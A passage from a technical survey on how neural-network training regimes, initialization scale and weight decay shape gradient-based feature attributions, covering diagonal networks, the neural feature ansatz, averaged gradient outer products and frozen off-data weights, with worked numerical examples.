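The conditions for this minimum give βᵢ = 2α² sinh(sᵢ), where s is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If α is large, fitting the data requires only small values of sᵢ, for which sinh(sᵢ) ≈ sᵢ, so β is also approximately a weighted sum of the training inputs. If α is small, the sᵢ have to be large. In that range sinh grows exponentially, so moderate differences between the sᵢ become large ratios between the weights βᵢ.

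In the earlier case of a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and label 1, the gradient of the trained model depends on α as follows:

| α | Gradient | Importance of x₁ relative to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | 0.01 |

In the lazy limit, the relative sizes of the starting weights also matter. If u₁ and v₁ start twice as large as u₂ and v₂, the gradient for large α changes from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.25), which reverses the ranking. For small α it still approaches (0, 0.5).

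The L1 limit can be hard to reach. For some problems, a two-layer diagonal network needs an exponentially small α, and training then starts very slowly because the parameters begin near zero, which is a saddle point of the loss. With three or more layers, Woodworth and colleagues found that α needs to be only polynomially small.

Training from very small weights also adds features to the explanation one at a time. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe such training as a series of long plateaus, each ending when a dormant neuron becomes active and the loss drops. They prove that this description becomes exact for diagonal linear networks as the starting weights shrink to zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature with half the true weight of another takes about twice as long to appear. An explanation computed on an early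 plateau can therefore give almost no weight to a feature that the finished model uses.

### One relevant input among a thousand

Suppose a diagonal linear network has to learn y = x₁ from 100 examples, each with 1,000 independent standard Gaussian inputs. With a large α, it reaches the L2 solution, which is the projection of the true weights (1, 0, …, 0) onto the 100-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. Projecting onto a random space of this size keeps about a tenth of a vector's squared length, so the learned weights have a squared length of about 0.1. The weight on x₁ equals this squared length, as it does for any projection of (1, 0, …, 0), so it is also about 0.1. It contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared length, and the other 999 weights contribute the remaining 0.09. The L1 solution almost certainly recovers the true weights exactly.

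| | L2 solution | L1 solution |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative for x₁ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Typical size of an irrelevant derivative | 0.0095 | 0 |
| Largest irrelevant derivative | about 0.03 | 0 |
| Share of squared gradient on irrelevant inputs | 90% | 0% |
| Mean squared error on new inputs | 0.9 | 0 |

In the L2 solution, x₁ has by far the largest derivative, about ten times that of a typical irrelevant feature. A heat map of the absolute derivatives would therefore rank the right feature first, but it would still look like noise because x₁ would have only about 1.3% of the total brightness.

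Ranking x₁ first takes much less data than producing a clean map. With n examples and d inputs, where n is much smaller than d, the derivative for x₁ is about √n times as large as a typical irrelevant one, but it accounts for only n/d of the squared gradient. When d is 1,000, the largest of the 999 irrelevant derivatives is usually about 3.4 times the typical size. x₁ would therefore often fail to rank first with ten examples, but would almost always rank first with 100. A clean map would take close to 1,000 examples.

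The ranking also gets worse with more relevant inputs. If y depends equally on ten inputs and has the same variance as before, each of the ten gets a derivative of about 0.03 in the L2 solution, similar to the largest derivative among the irrelevant inputs. About three of the ten highest-ranked inputs would then be irrelevant. The L1 solution should still find all ten, since Woodworth and colleagues note that it needs on the order of r log d examples for r relevant inputs, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d.

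The noisy map nevertheless describes the L2 model accurately, because the model's output does depend on all 999 irrelevant inputs. The model's error on new inputs is 0.9, barely better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. SmoothGrad would not reduce the noise in the map, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace noisy gradients to the network's architecture, but here the noise comes entirely from the solution that training selected.

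Small derivatives on irrelevant inputs can also add up to a large effect. Changing every input by about 0.04, in the direction given by the sign of its derivative, typically reverses the sign of the L2 model's output. Reversing the sign of the L1 model's output typically takes a change of about 1 in x₁. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) showed that lazy nonlinear networks can generalise well and still be vulnerable to a single gradient step on the input.

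### Why rich training is not always enough

The diagonal network finds x₁ partly because each input has its own parameters. A fully connected network doesn't favor individual coordinates, even in rich training. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, consider any network with a fully connected first layer and initial weights whose distribution is unchanged by rotation. If we rotate all the inputs, gradient descent rotates the first-layer weights in the same way, so the predictions stay the same.

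On Gaussian data, such a network must have the same expected error for y = x₁ as for a target that depends on any other direction. Its error therefore can't be lower than the best achievable when the direction is random. In the thousand-input example, 100 examples determine a part of the true direction with about 10% of its squared length, and give no information about the direction of the rest. The expected squared error is then at least 0.9, which the L2 solution achieves.

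Warmuth and colleagues do not discuss explanations, but their argument also implies a minimum error for the gradient. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance of a function of standard Gaussian inputs is at most the average squared length of its gradient. Applied to f(x) − x₁, this implies that the average squared distance between ∇f(x) and the correct gradient (1, 0, …, 0) is at least 0.9. A constant error in f cannot account for this, because subtracting the average output keeps the method rotation invariant. Rescaling the gradient does not remove the error either, because the bound still holds after multiplying f by any constant. The gradient can still rank x₁ highest, as the L2 solution shows. The bound does not cover convolutional networks, or Adam, which treats each coordinate separately.

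#### Noisy labels

Label noise extends the problem to datasets with more examples than inputs. Warmuth and colleagues studied d orthogonal inputs, each repeated m times, with labels equal to x₁ plus noise of standard deviation σ. For a linear model trained by any rotation-invariant method, the expected squared distance between its weights and the correct ones is at least

((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

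With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 examples and σ = 1, this is 0.09. The same bound applies to the gradient.

A diagonal network can do better if training stops at the right time, because its weights pass very close to the correct sparse solution before turning away to fit the noise. With more examples than inputs, the least-squares solution is unique, so every method that minimises the loss eventually reaches the same explanation. The network's advantage therefore comes only from the path its weights take before then. In the cases Warmuth and colleagues examined, Adam's path curves the other way, and it learns the noise before the signal.

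Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, found a similar gap in classification. Their labels are random, with probabilities that depend on s of the d inputs through a logistic function. With n examples, rotation-invariant methods have an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n. For a diagonal network with early stopping, they give a rate of order (s log d)/n. This rate holds only up to an error term, because their bound on the relevant weights contains one that does not shrink with more data. For an explanation to leave out the irrelevant inputs, the weights on them must be small, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that the total squared weight on these inputs is small when d is large.

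Training on the true probability for each example, instead of a randomly drawn label, can remove the problem. If there are more examples than inputs, minimising the loss then recovers the correct weights exactly. In this setting, a model trained on another model's output probabilities (distillation) could have a much cleaner gradient than one trained on the original labels.

### How rich training confines the gradient

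Rich training helps a fully connected network when it has enough data to find the relevant directions. The network has the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is the matrix of first-layer weights and g includes any biases. Its input gradient is Wᵀ∇g(Wx), which always lies in the row space of W, as with the projection P in the work on simplicity bias. If W has rank 1, all the gradients lie along a single line, and explanations of different inputs can differ only in sign and length.

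Trained weights are usually only approximately low-rank. If W = L + E, where L has low rank and E is small, the part of the gradient outside the row space of L has length at most ‖E‖ · ‖∇g(Wx)‖. In lazy training, W stays close to its random starting value. If there are at least as many hidden units as input dimensions, the rows of W usually span the whole input space, so they place no restriction on the gradient. The neural feature ansatz relates W to gradients averaged over many inputs.

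Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, measured how first-layer weights adapt. Their inputs were Gaussian, and the label depended only on whether x₁ fell inside an interval. They trained a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units and rescaled its output to switch between the lazy and rich regimes. In the rich regime, the weights on x₁ grew larger than the others by a factor roughly proportional to √p, where p is the number of training examples. In the lazy regime, the distribution of weights kept its original shape.

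The √p arises because a finite sample contains chance correlations of order 1/√p between the label and the irrelevant inputs. Early in rich training, all of a neuron's weights grow exponentially at the same rate, but only these chance correlations drive the irrelevant ones. With 10,000 examples, a neuron's irrelevant weights should therefore be on the order of a hundredth of its weight on x₁.

This suggests that gradients in the rich regime should mostly point along x₁, but the weight ratio does not measure gradients directly. Where the output is flat in x₁, the neurons' contributions to the x₁ derivative cancel, and derivatives with respect to irrelevant inputs can dominate the gradient. A lazy network's gradient also need not be equally large along all inputs. Its trained output comes from tiny weight changes that the scale factor amplifies, and these changes can be larger for x₁ than for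 other inputs even if the weights as a whole are not.

The effect on accuracy was clearer. With ten inputs, the predicted test error falls as p^−0.36 in the lazy regime and p^−0.68 in the rich one, and the experiments were consistent with both rates. A lazy network did almost as well as the rich one when the researchers shrank the irrelevant inputs by a factor proportional to √p before training. This supports the idea that the main benefit of rich training in this task is learning to ignore the irrelevant inputs. The result is compatible with the rotation argument because there were many more examples than inputs, so the network could find the relevant direction from the data.

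### Feature learning without useful features

A network can change its hidden layers a great deal without learning anything that generalises. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change in the tangent kernel during training did not distinguish between the two. For a fully connected network on synthetic data, it did, but the difference disappeared when they rescaled the output, even though rescaling barely affected the test error.

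The number of last-hidden-layer features needed to account for 95% of the network's output also didn't distinguish training on correct labels from training on shuffled ones. Gradients confined to a few directions are therefore not evidence that those directions carry real information. A network that has memorised random labels is useless, yet its gradients can be equally concentrated and still describe it accurately.

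The division into two regimes may also be too coarse. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes using a network's last hidden layer, and how the shape of each class's cloud of activations changed. They found several stages within a single training run and different learning strategies in networks with different degrees of richness. Two networks classed as rich could therefore have learned different features, and their explanations might differ.

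Even a rich network that has learned the right concept can have a misleading gradient. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained networks to decide whether two vectors were the same. Rich networks learned the task from few distinct vectors, whatever their dimension d. Lazy networks needed many more, up to order d² in the theory. Tong and Pehlevan argue that rich training leads to a solution of the same general kind as

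f(z₁, z₂) = |S(z₁) + S(z₂)| − ρ|S(z₁) − S(z₂)|,

where S adds up the coordinates of a vector and ρ is large. A positive score means "same".

When the two vectors are identical, the second term is zero and at a kink. Standard software sets the derivative of a ReLU to zero there, so the computed gradient comes only from the first term and has the same value, 1 or −1, for every coordinate. The gradient explanation therefore omits the comparison that the network has learned to make between the vectors. When ρ is greater than 1, changing any single coordinate in either direction lowers the score, because the vectors are then no longer equal, but the gradient implies that a small change in one direction would raise it.

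Few experiments have scored explanations while varying the training regime. The closest ones measure other quantities, such as first-layer weights (Paccolat and colleagues) or test accuracy (Tong and Pehlevan). To test directly whether the regime affects explanations, researchers could train the same network on BlockMNIST with several output scales and measure how much of each gradient falls on the half of the image that contains the digit. They would need to compare networks with similar accuracy, since otherwise a worse explanation might only reflect a worse model.

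## Gradients averaged over many inputs

Averaging gradients over a dataset shows which features a model responds to overall, and the average is sometimes more reliable for this purpose than a single gradient is for explaining one prediction. In the ten-coordinate leakage example, no single explanation picks out the signal coordinate, but the average correctly identifies the five coordinates that matter for the task. Several theorems describe averaged gradients directly, so applying them to explanations takes less inference than applying theorems about weights or predictions.

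### Signed and squared averages

The simplest average keeps the sign of each derivative, so positive and negative values can cancel. Let f(x) = x₁x₂, where each coordinate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), so each derivative is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The mean gradient is therefore (0, 0), the same as for a model that depends on neither coordinate.

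Squaring prevents this. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a model over n inputs is the matrix

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Each diagonal entry of M is the mean squared derivative for one coordinate, and each off-diagonal entry is the mean product of two derivatives. For f(x) = x₁x₂, M is the identity matrix, so both coordinates are equally important. The top eigenvector of M is the direction in which small changes to the inputs affect the output most on average (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025, *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*).

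Squared averages have the opposite weakness, because they keep rapid fluctuations that barely affect the output. Take f(x) = x₂ + 0.1 cos(100x₁), adapted from an example by Tansley and colleagues, with x₁ uniform between −π and π. Changing x₁ can move the output by at most 0.2, but the derivative with respect to x₁ is −10 sin(100x₁), which has a mean square of 50. The mean square for x₂ is only 1, so the AGOP ranks x₁ far above x₂. The mean signed gradient is (0, 1), which describes the model better. In either example, computing both averages would show that they disagree, but not which one is more accurate.

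Neither average removes an error that all the gradients share. In the earlier example with one relevant input feature among a thousand, the minimum-L2 solution has the same gradient everywhere, so the average gradient is as noisy as any single gradient.

### The neural feature ansatz

The AGOP became prominent as a possible account of what hidden layers learn in the rich regime. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that the weight matrix W of each layer in a trained network satisfies

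WᵀW ∝ AGOP,

with gradients taken with respect to that layer's input. They called this the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an assumed form that has to prove itself by its results. Later versions raise the AGOP to a power α, and the 2024 journal article proposes α = 1/2. In the first layer, the diagonal of WᵀW contains the sum of squared weights on each input coordinate. If the ansatz holds, the coordinates with the largest weights are also the ones with the largest average gradients.

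If f(x) = g(Wx), the input gradient is Wᵀ∇g(Wx), so the AGOP equals WᵀCW, where C is the average outer product of ∇g. The ansatz therefore holds with α = 1 whenever C is a multiple of the identity. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs when the layers above W are random and infinitely wide. But trained upper layers are not random, and the researchers' other proofs cover cases such as a single training example or a single gradient step, so the main support for the ansatz is experimental.

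They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the two matrices, which removes one source of disagreement. The median correlation was above 0.85. On four tasks from CelebA, the first-layer correlations ranged from 0.970 to 0.998.

One experiment tested whether the average shows features that the model uses. A network trained to detect lipstick reached 90.79% accuracy, but the diagonal of its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the highlighted eye region lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The difference would be less striking if the eye region covered many more pixels than the lips, but the network relied on something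 other than lipstick. The replacement test was needed because highlighting alone does not establish reliance. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, gradients also highlighted a tag in models that did not rely on it.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the AGOP to improve a kernel method. Their recursive feature machine fits a kernel model, computes its AGOP, uses it to rescale the inputs, and fits the model again. Its average accuracy on the 121 tabular datasets was 85.37%, compared with 83.76% for the same type of kernel without rescaling. This suggests that an imperfect model's averaged gradients contain information about features that the model has not fully used.

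### Depth and weight decay

For linear networks, the relation between weights and gradients can be exact, but the power depends on depth. Tansley and colleagues studied networks of the form f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. Such a network is balanced if W_lW_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} for every pair of adjacent layers, and gradient flow keeps a balanced network balanced. With two layers, the AGOP is

W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

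Repeating the substitution for L layers gives (W₁ᵀW₁)^L, so W₁ᵀW₁ equals the AGOP to the power 1/L. (With several outputs, the AGOP sums the outer products over the outputs.)

First-layer weights can therefore greatly understate differences in importance. Suppose the mean squared gradient is 10,000 times as large in one direction as in another. In a balanced four-layer network, the corresponding squared weights differ only by a factor of 10. Typical gradients then differ by a factor of 100, which is the correct difference in sensitivity, while typical weights differ by a factor of only about 3.

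The identity holds from the start of training if the initial weights are balanced, so agreement between weights and gradients does not by itself show that the network has learned anything. Gradient flow alone preserves any initial imbalance exactly, but weight decay of strength λ shrinks it in proportion to e^(−2λt). Tansley and colleagues proved that the gap between W₁ᵀW₁ and the AGOP to the power 1/L then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt/L). In their experiments with stochastic gradient descent, networks that started unbalanced also came to satisfy the identity if weight decay was strong enough, but deeper networks took longer.

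### When the ansatz fails

Nonlinear networks can violate the ansatz for every power α. Tansley and colleagues give the example

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂),

with inputs equally likely to fall in each of the four quadrants. Two hidden neurons without biases can compute this function exactly, one for each coordinate. With all weights equal to 1, W is the identity matrix, and so is WᵀW.

The derivative for x₁ is 1 when x₁ > 0 and 0 otherwise, and likewise for x₂. (The paper prints these thresholds as 1 instead of 0, apparently by mistake, since only 0 gives the AGOP it states.) Each derivative is 1 on half the inputs, and both are 1 on a quarter of them. The AGOP is therefore

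(1/4) × [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

Its eigenvalues are 3/4 in the direction (1, 1) and 1/4 in the direction (1, −1). Raising the matrix to a positive power keeps these eigenvalues unequal, so no such power is proportional to the identity.

The failure does not change the ranking of coordinates, because both matrices have equal diagonal entries, but it does affect directions. The AGOP correctly shows that the output is more sensitive on average to raising both coordinates together than to raising one and lowering the other, while WᵀW does not show this difference. Common measures of agreement can also hide the failure. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.89. The Pearson correlation between their entries, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, is exactly 1, because adding a constant to every entry does not change it. The perfect score is partly due to the matrices being so small,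 but it shows that a high correlation does not establish proportionality.

Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and output weight zero changes WᵀW to [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The ansatz now holds with α = 1, although the network still computes the same function. Whether the ansatz holds can therefore depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights training produces.

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a two-layer ReLU network that learns a linear target, βθ·x, from Gaussian inputs. With four or more neurons, infinitely many sets of weights compute the target with neurons that do not point along θ. All of them have the same AGOP, β²θθᵀ, which has rank one. If the neurons point along more than one line, WᵀW has a higher rank, and the ansatz fails. But Tsikouras and colleagues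 proved that stochastic gradient descent from sufficiently small weights brings every neuron close to θ or −θ, which makes WᵀW nearly proportional to θθᵀ. In this case, the ansatz holds approximately because of implicit bias.

They also showed that when the network's typical prediction error is of order βε, the mean squared gradient outside the direction θ is at most of order β²ε². A small prediction error alone would not guarantee this, as the cosine example shows. The bound implies that most individual gradients point nearly along θ, so in this setting single explanations are about as reliable as the average.

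### An identity that holds at convergence

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative to the ansatz from the conditions that weights must satisfy when training converges. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a weight-decay penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖². At a critical point, the derivative with respect to W is zero. For the first layer, this means

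λW + (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ = 0,

where δᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to Wxᵢ. Multiplying by Wᵀ turns Wᵀδᵢ into the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ₓℓᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

On the diagonal of this identity, the sum of squared first-layer weights on coordinate j equals −1/λ times the average of xᵢⱼ · ∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ over the training data. This product is input times gradient, computed for the loss instead of the logit and averaged without taking absolute values. At convergence, the average therefore recovers the size of the first-layer weights on each coordinate exactly.

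In five-layer ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that this identity generally matched the final weights better than the AGOP did. But on CIFAR-10 the match was poor for most of training and improved sharply only near the end, so the identity is of little use for networks whose training stops early.

They also constructed data for which the AGOP is almost unrelated to the weights. The target is y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Nearly every input is (1, 1, 0, 0), and in the remaining 0.001% each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 at random. At the common input, the target's gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0). The last two entries are zero because the derivative with respect to x₃ is x₄, the derivative with respect to x₄ is x₃, and both coordinates are zero. The AGOP is therefore concentrated on x₁ and x₂, but the network needs larger weights on x₃ and x₄ to compute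 the larger term. After training, the AGOP's cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068, while the convergence identity's prediction had a similarity of 0.994.

The example shows how much an averaged gradient depends on the inputs chosen. If the network computes the target exactly, the mean squared derivative is about 24 times as large for x₁ as for x₃ on the training distribution, but it would be 2,500 times as large for x₃ as for x₁ if all the inputs took random values. Both rankings are correct for the inputs they cover. An auditor who averages over ordinary data could miss a feature that controls the model's output on rare inputs.

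On less extreme data, the two approaches usually agree. For kernels that depend on inner products, Boix-Adsera and colleagues showed that the AGOP and a version of their matrix are both sums over pairs of training examples and differ only in how they measure each pair's similarity. In an experiment on modular arithmetic, the two similarity measures were almost proportional, which may explain why the ansatz works as often as it does.

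### Finding relevant directions before predicting well

Averaged gradients can identify relevant directions even when the model predicts badly. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied targets that depend on d inputs only through a few directions in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*. They fitted a fixed kernel method, which is close to lazy training, and computed the fitted model's average gradient outer product (AGOP).

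One of Zhu and colleagues' targets is z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, where z is the projection of the input onto a single unknown direction. The linear and fourth-degree parts contribute equally to the target's variance. With more than d but fewer than d² examples, the kernel method learns essentially only the linear part, so its squared error remains about half the variance. Learning the whole target would take on the order of d⁴ examples. But the linear part depends on the unknown direction too, and Zhu and colleagues proved that the top eigenvector of the AGOP converges to that direction as d grows. More generally, the AGOP recovers all the relevant directions if the learned part of the target depends on all of them.

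This is consistent with the noisy maps of lazy models in the thousand-input example, because that example had ten times as many inputs as training examples. The theorem also requires inputs of ±1 and relevant directions spread over many coordinates. A target that depends only on x₁ violates the second condition, even though a ranking of coordinates would be most useful for such a target. Experiments with directions spread over only about four of 100 coordinates suggest that this condition is stricter than necessary.

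### Controlling false discoveries

*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) proves a guarantee on the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant, when features are selected using an averaged gradient. A feature is irrelevant if the label is independent of it given all the other features, so the theorem is about which features are available to predict the label, not which ones the network uses. A suppressor variable counts as relevant because it helps predict the label once the other features are known.

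The method sums the signed gradients over the training data, giving each feature j a score ξⱼ. The proof uses the same kind of rotation argument as Warmuth and colleagues:

1. The label depends on the inputs only through some set of relevant directions. Consider any rotation of the input space that leaves those directions fixed.
2. The rotation does not change the labels. By assumption, it does not change the distribution of the inputs or of the initial first-layer weights either.
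3. Each step of stochastic gradient descent on the rotated data produces the same network with rotated first-layer weights. The summed gradient therefore rotates in the same way.
4. The part of the summed gradient outside the relevant directions is then equally likely to point in any direction. An irrelevant feature's score is symmetric around zero and approximately Gaussian when there are many features.

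The symmetry holds at any training step fixed in advance, so the proof does not require training to converge. The proof also holds for any depth, width, and number of examples.

To use the symmetry, Sawaya splits the data in half and trains a separate network on each half, which gives every feature two independent scores. The combined score is the smaller of their absolute values, with a plus sign if the scores have the same sign and a minus sign if they differ. Irrelevant features are about equally likely to get positive and negative combined scores, while relevant ones should get large positive scores. For a threshold u, the number of features scoring below −u therefore estimates the number of irrelevant features scoring above u. If 100 features score above u and eight score below −u, the estimated false discovery rate is 8%. Sawaya chooses the smallest u that keeps this estimate at or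 below the target.

The assumption about the inputs is restrictive. Independent Gaussian inputs with equal variance satisfy it, but discrete inputs and many kinds of correlated features do not. The first layer must be fully connected, which excludes convolutional networks applied directly to pixels. The final guarantee also requires the number of relevant features with strong and consistent scores to grow in proportion to the total number of features.

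Even under these conditions, the theorem does not guarantee that the method finds the relevant features, since selecting nothing produces no false discoveries. In one experiment, 250 of 500 Gaussian features were relevant and the target false discovery rate was 10%. The results for a fully connected network and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, were:

| Training examples | False discoveries, fully connected | Relevant features found, fully connected | False discoveries, LSTM | Relevant features found, LSTM |
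|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.5% | 83.0% | 10.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 18.6% | 7.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 4.0% |

With 500 examples, the fully connected network found only about eight of the 250 relevant features on average, so a feature's absence from the selected list is weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

More data would not help with every target. Sawaya notes that averaging signed scores can cancel the signal when the target is an even function, meaning one that does not change when all the inputs change sign. For example, even a network that had learned the product x₁x₂ perfectly would give both features average scores near zero. Replacing the signed sum with the AGOP's diagonal would preserve this signal, but the diagonal's entries are never negative. Irrelevant features would then no longer have scores symmetric around zero, which the method needs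 to estimate its false discoveries.

Sawaya leaves explanations of single inputs to future work. Extending the guarantee to them would require a new definition of a false discovery, because the current one classifies each feature as relevant or irrelevant for the whole dataset. Under the current definition, all five informative coordinates in the leakage example would count as correct discoveries at every input, including the four that carry no signal at that input.

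## Gradient components in directions the data never vary in

The network's random starting weights add noise to its gradients that averaging over many inputs does not fully remove. If some pixels are black in every training image, or one input is always a fixed multiple of another, the data never vary along certain directions in input space. The training loss does not depend on how the network responds along these directions, and plain gradient descent leaves the starting weights there unchanged. The main theorem on this effect is about the input gradient itself, so it applies directly to gradient explanations.

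### Weights that training never changes

Consider a two-layer network f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x). For a training example x with label y = ±1, the derivative of the loss with respect to wⱼ is

ℓ′(y f(x)) · y · uⱼ · aⱼ(x) · x,

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss and aⱼ(x) is 1 if neuron j is active and 0 otherwise. Everything before the final x is a single number, so, as in linear regression, each step moves wⱼ by a combination of training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace P, wⱼ can only move within P. The part of wⱼ perpendicular to P keeps its starting value, however long training lasts. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) describes the same effect as a "frozen subspace" of the weights.

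The argument also covers the first layer of deeper fully connected networks. However, a pixel that always has the same non-zero value acts as an extra bias, so training does change its weights. A convolutional filter sees small patches from all over the image, and these probably vary in every direction, so training could change the filter's weights in every direction too. Adam leaves the weights on an always-black pixel unchanged because their derivative is always zero. But if all the data are multiples of (1, 2), Adam takes nearly equal steps in both coordinates, which also changes the weights in the perpendicular direction, where the data never vary.

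### A case with 1,000 inputs

Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and m hidden neurons, and the data lie in a 10-dimensional subspace. The first-layer weights start with variance 1/1,000, and the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. The part of the input gradient orthogonal to the subspace is a sum over the active neurons. Each one contributes the orthogonal part of its first-layer weights, which training leaves unchanged, multiplied by its output weight.

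Each frozen part covers 990 dimensions, so its expected squared length is 990/1,000 = 0.99. Multiplying by the output weight reduces this to 0.99/m. The frozen parts are independent and have mean zero, so their expected squared lengths add. With half the neurons active, the total is (m/2) × 0.99/m = 0.495 at any width. Chance variation is about 4.5%.

The gradient components in directions the data never vary in carry no information about the task. The data influence which neurons are active, but the frozen parts of the weights don't affect the scores or activations on the data, so they stay random whichever neurons are active.

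How much this noise matters depends on the size of the inputs. For a ReLU network without biases, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. Only the on-data part of the gradient contributes to this product, so its length must be at least |f(x)|/‖x‖. For a score of 5, this gives:

| Length of the input | Smallest squared on-data gradient | Largest off-data share of squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| √10 | 2.5 | 17% |
| √1,000 | 0.025 | 95% |

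If the ten data directions are mixtures of all the pixels, the noise covers the whole heat map. In the second row's worst case, the noise is more than four times as large as the signal at a typical pixel.

Averaging signed gradients over the dataset helps little because different inputs share neurons. If each neuron is active on half the inputs, the squared noise falls only from 0.495 to about 0.25. Averaging over 100 networks with independent starting weights would reduce it to about 0.005.

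### The theorem and its remedies

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a lower bound for this setting with d inputs and ℓ off-data dimensions. Their starting weights have variance 1/d, and training changes only the first layer. At any input in the data subspace that activates k of the m neurons, the off-data gradient has length at least

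√(kℓ/(2md)),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). In the 1,000-input case, this guarantees a squared length of about 0.25, half the expected value.

They also proved that a perturbation along a single off-data direction can reverse the network's decision at any input in the subspace, with only its sign and length depending on the input. If a constant fraction of the dimensions are off-data and enough neurons are active, the length needed is at most proportional to the score. The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which would allow at most four neurons in the 1,000-input case. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation, and their bound on the gradient doesn't need it.

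The noisy explanation therefore describes local sensitivity accurately, since the network does react to changes in directions the data never vary in. But it doesn't show which features are available in the data, or which ones the network uses to tell ordinary inputs apart.

Smaller starting weights reduce the noise. Lowering their variance from 1/1,000 to 1/1,000,000 cuts the squared off-data gradient from 0.495 to about 0.0005, but it may also push training towards the rich regime and so change the on-data part of the explanation.

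Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the frozen weights by 1 − ηλ at every step of size η. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking them tenfold takes about 46,000 steps, or 118 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128. Visible noise can therefore remain after a short training run with weight decay.

Melamed and colleagues tested how starting weights affect the robustness of three-layer networks, using handwritten digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Shrinking the starting first-layer weights made the networks more robust to perturbations outside that subspace, but had almost no effect on their robustness to perturbations within it.

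The noise doesn't affect test accuracy if the test inputs lie in the same subspace as the training inputs. But if the training inputs fail to vary in some directions only because there are too few of them, new inputs will vary in those directions, and the noise can then show up in test accuracy. In experiments with deep linear networks, *Minnorm training* (2018) found that removing the frozen weights improved test performance.

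### Why this is compatible with margin maximisation

At a KKT point of the margin problem, each neuron's weights are a linear combination of training inputs, so they have no component orthogonal to all of those inputs. In the actual network, training leaves this component frozen at its initial value. The two facts are compatible because the KKT theorem concerns only the direction of the weights. The trained components grow without limit, so the frozen component's share of the total shrinks to zero.

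With fixed output weights, the gradient component in directions the data vary in grows like log t, where t is training time, while the component in directions the data never vary in stays constant. If both layers train, the output weights also grow, roughly like √(log t). The second component then grows too, but its share of the total gradient still shrinks.

The noise's share of the squared gradient can take a very long time to become small. In the 1,000-input case with inputs of length √1,000, suppose the on-data gradient is as small as the score allows. The noise and the on-data gradient are then equal in size when the score reaches about 22, where the loss is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The noise falls to 1% of the squared gradient only at a score of about 221, where the loss is about 10⁻⁹⁶.

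Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, likewise attribute the effect Melamed and colleagues found to finite training and large starting weights. They also study data in which each cluster has a small random shift in every direction. The weights at a KKT point include these shifts, whatever the starting weights were. The corresponding part of the gradient isn't pure noise, because the shifts help identify the cluster and therefore the label.

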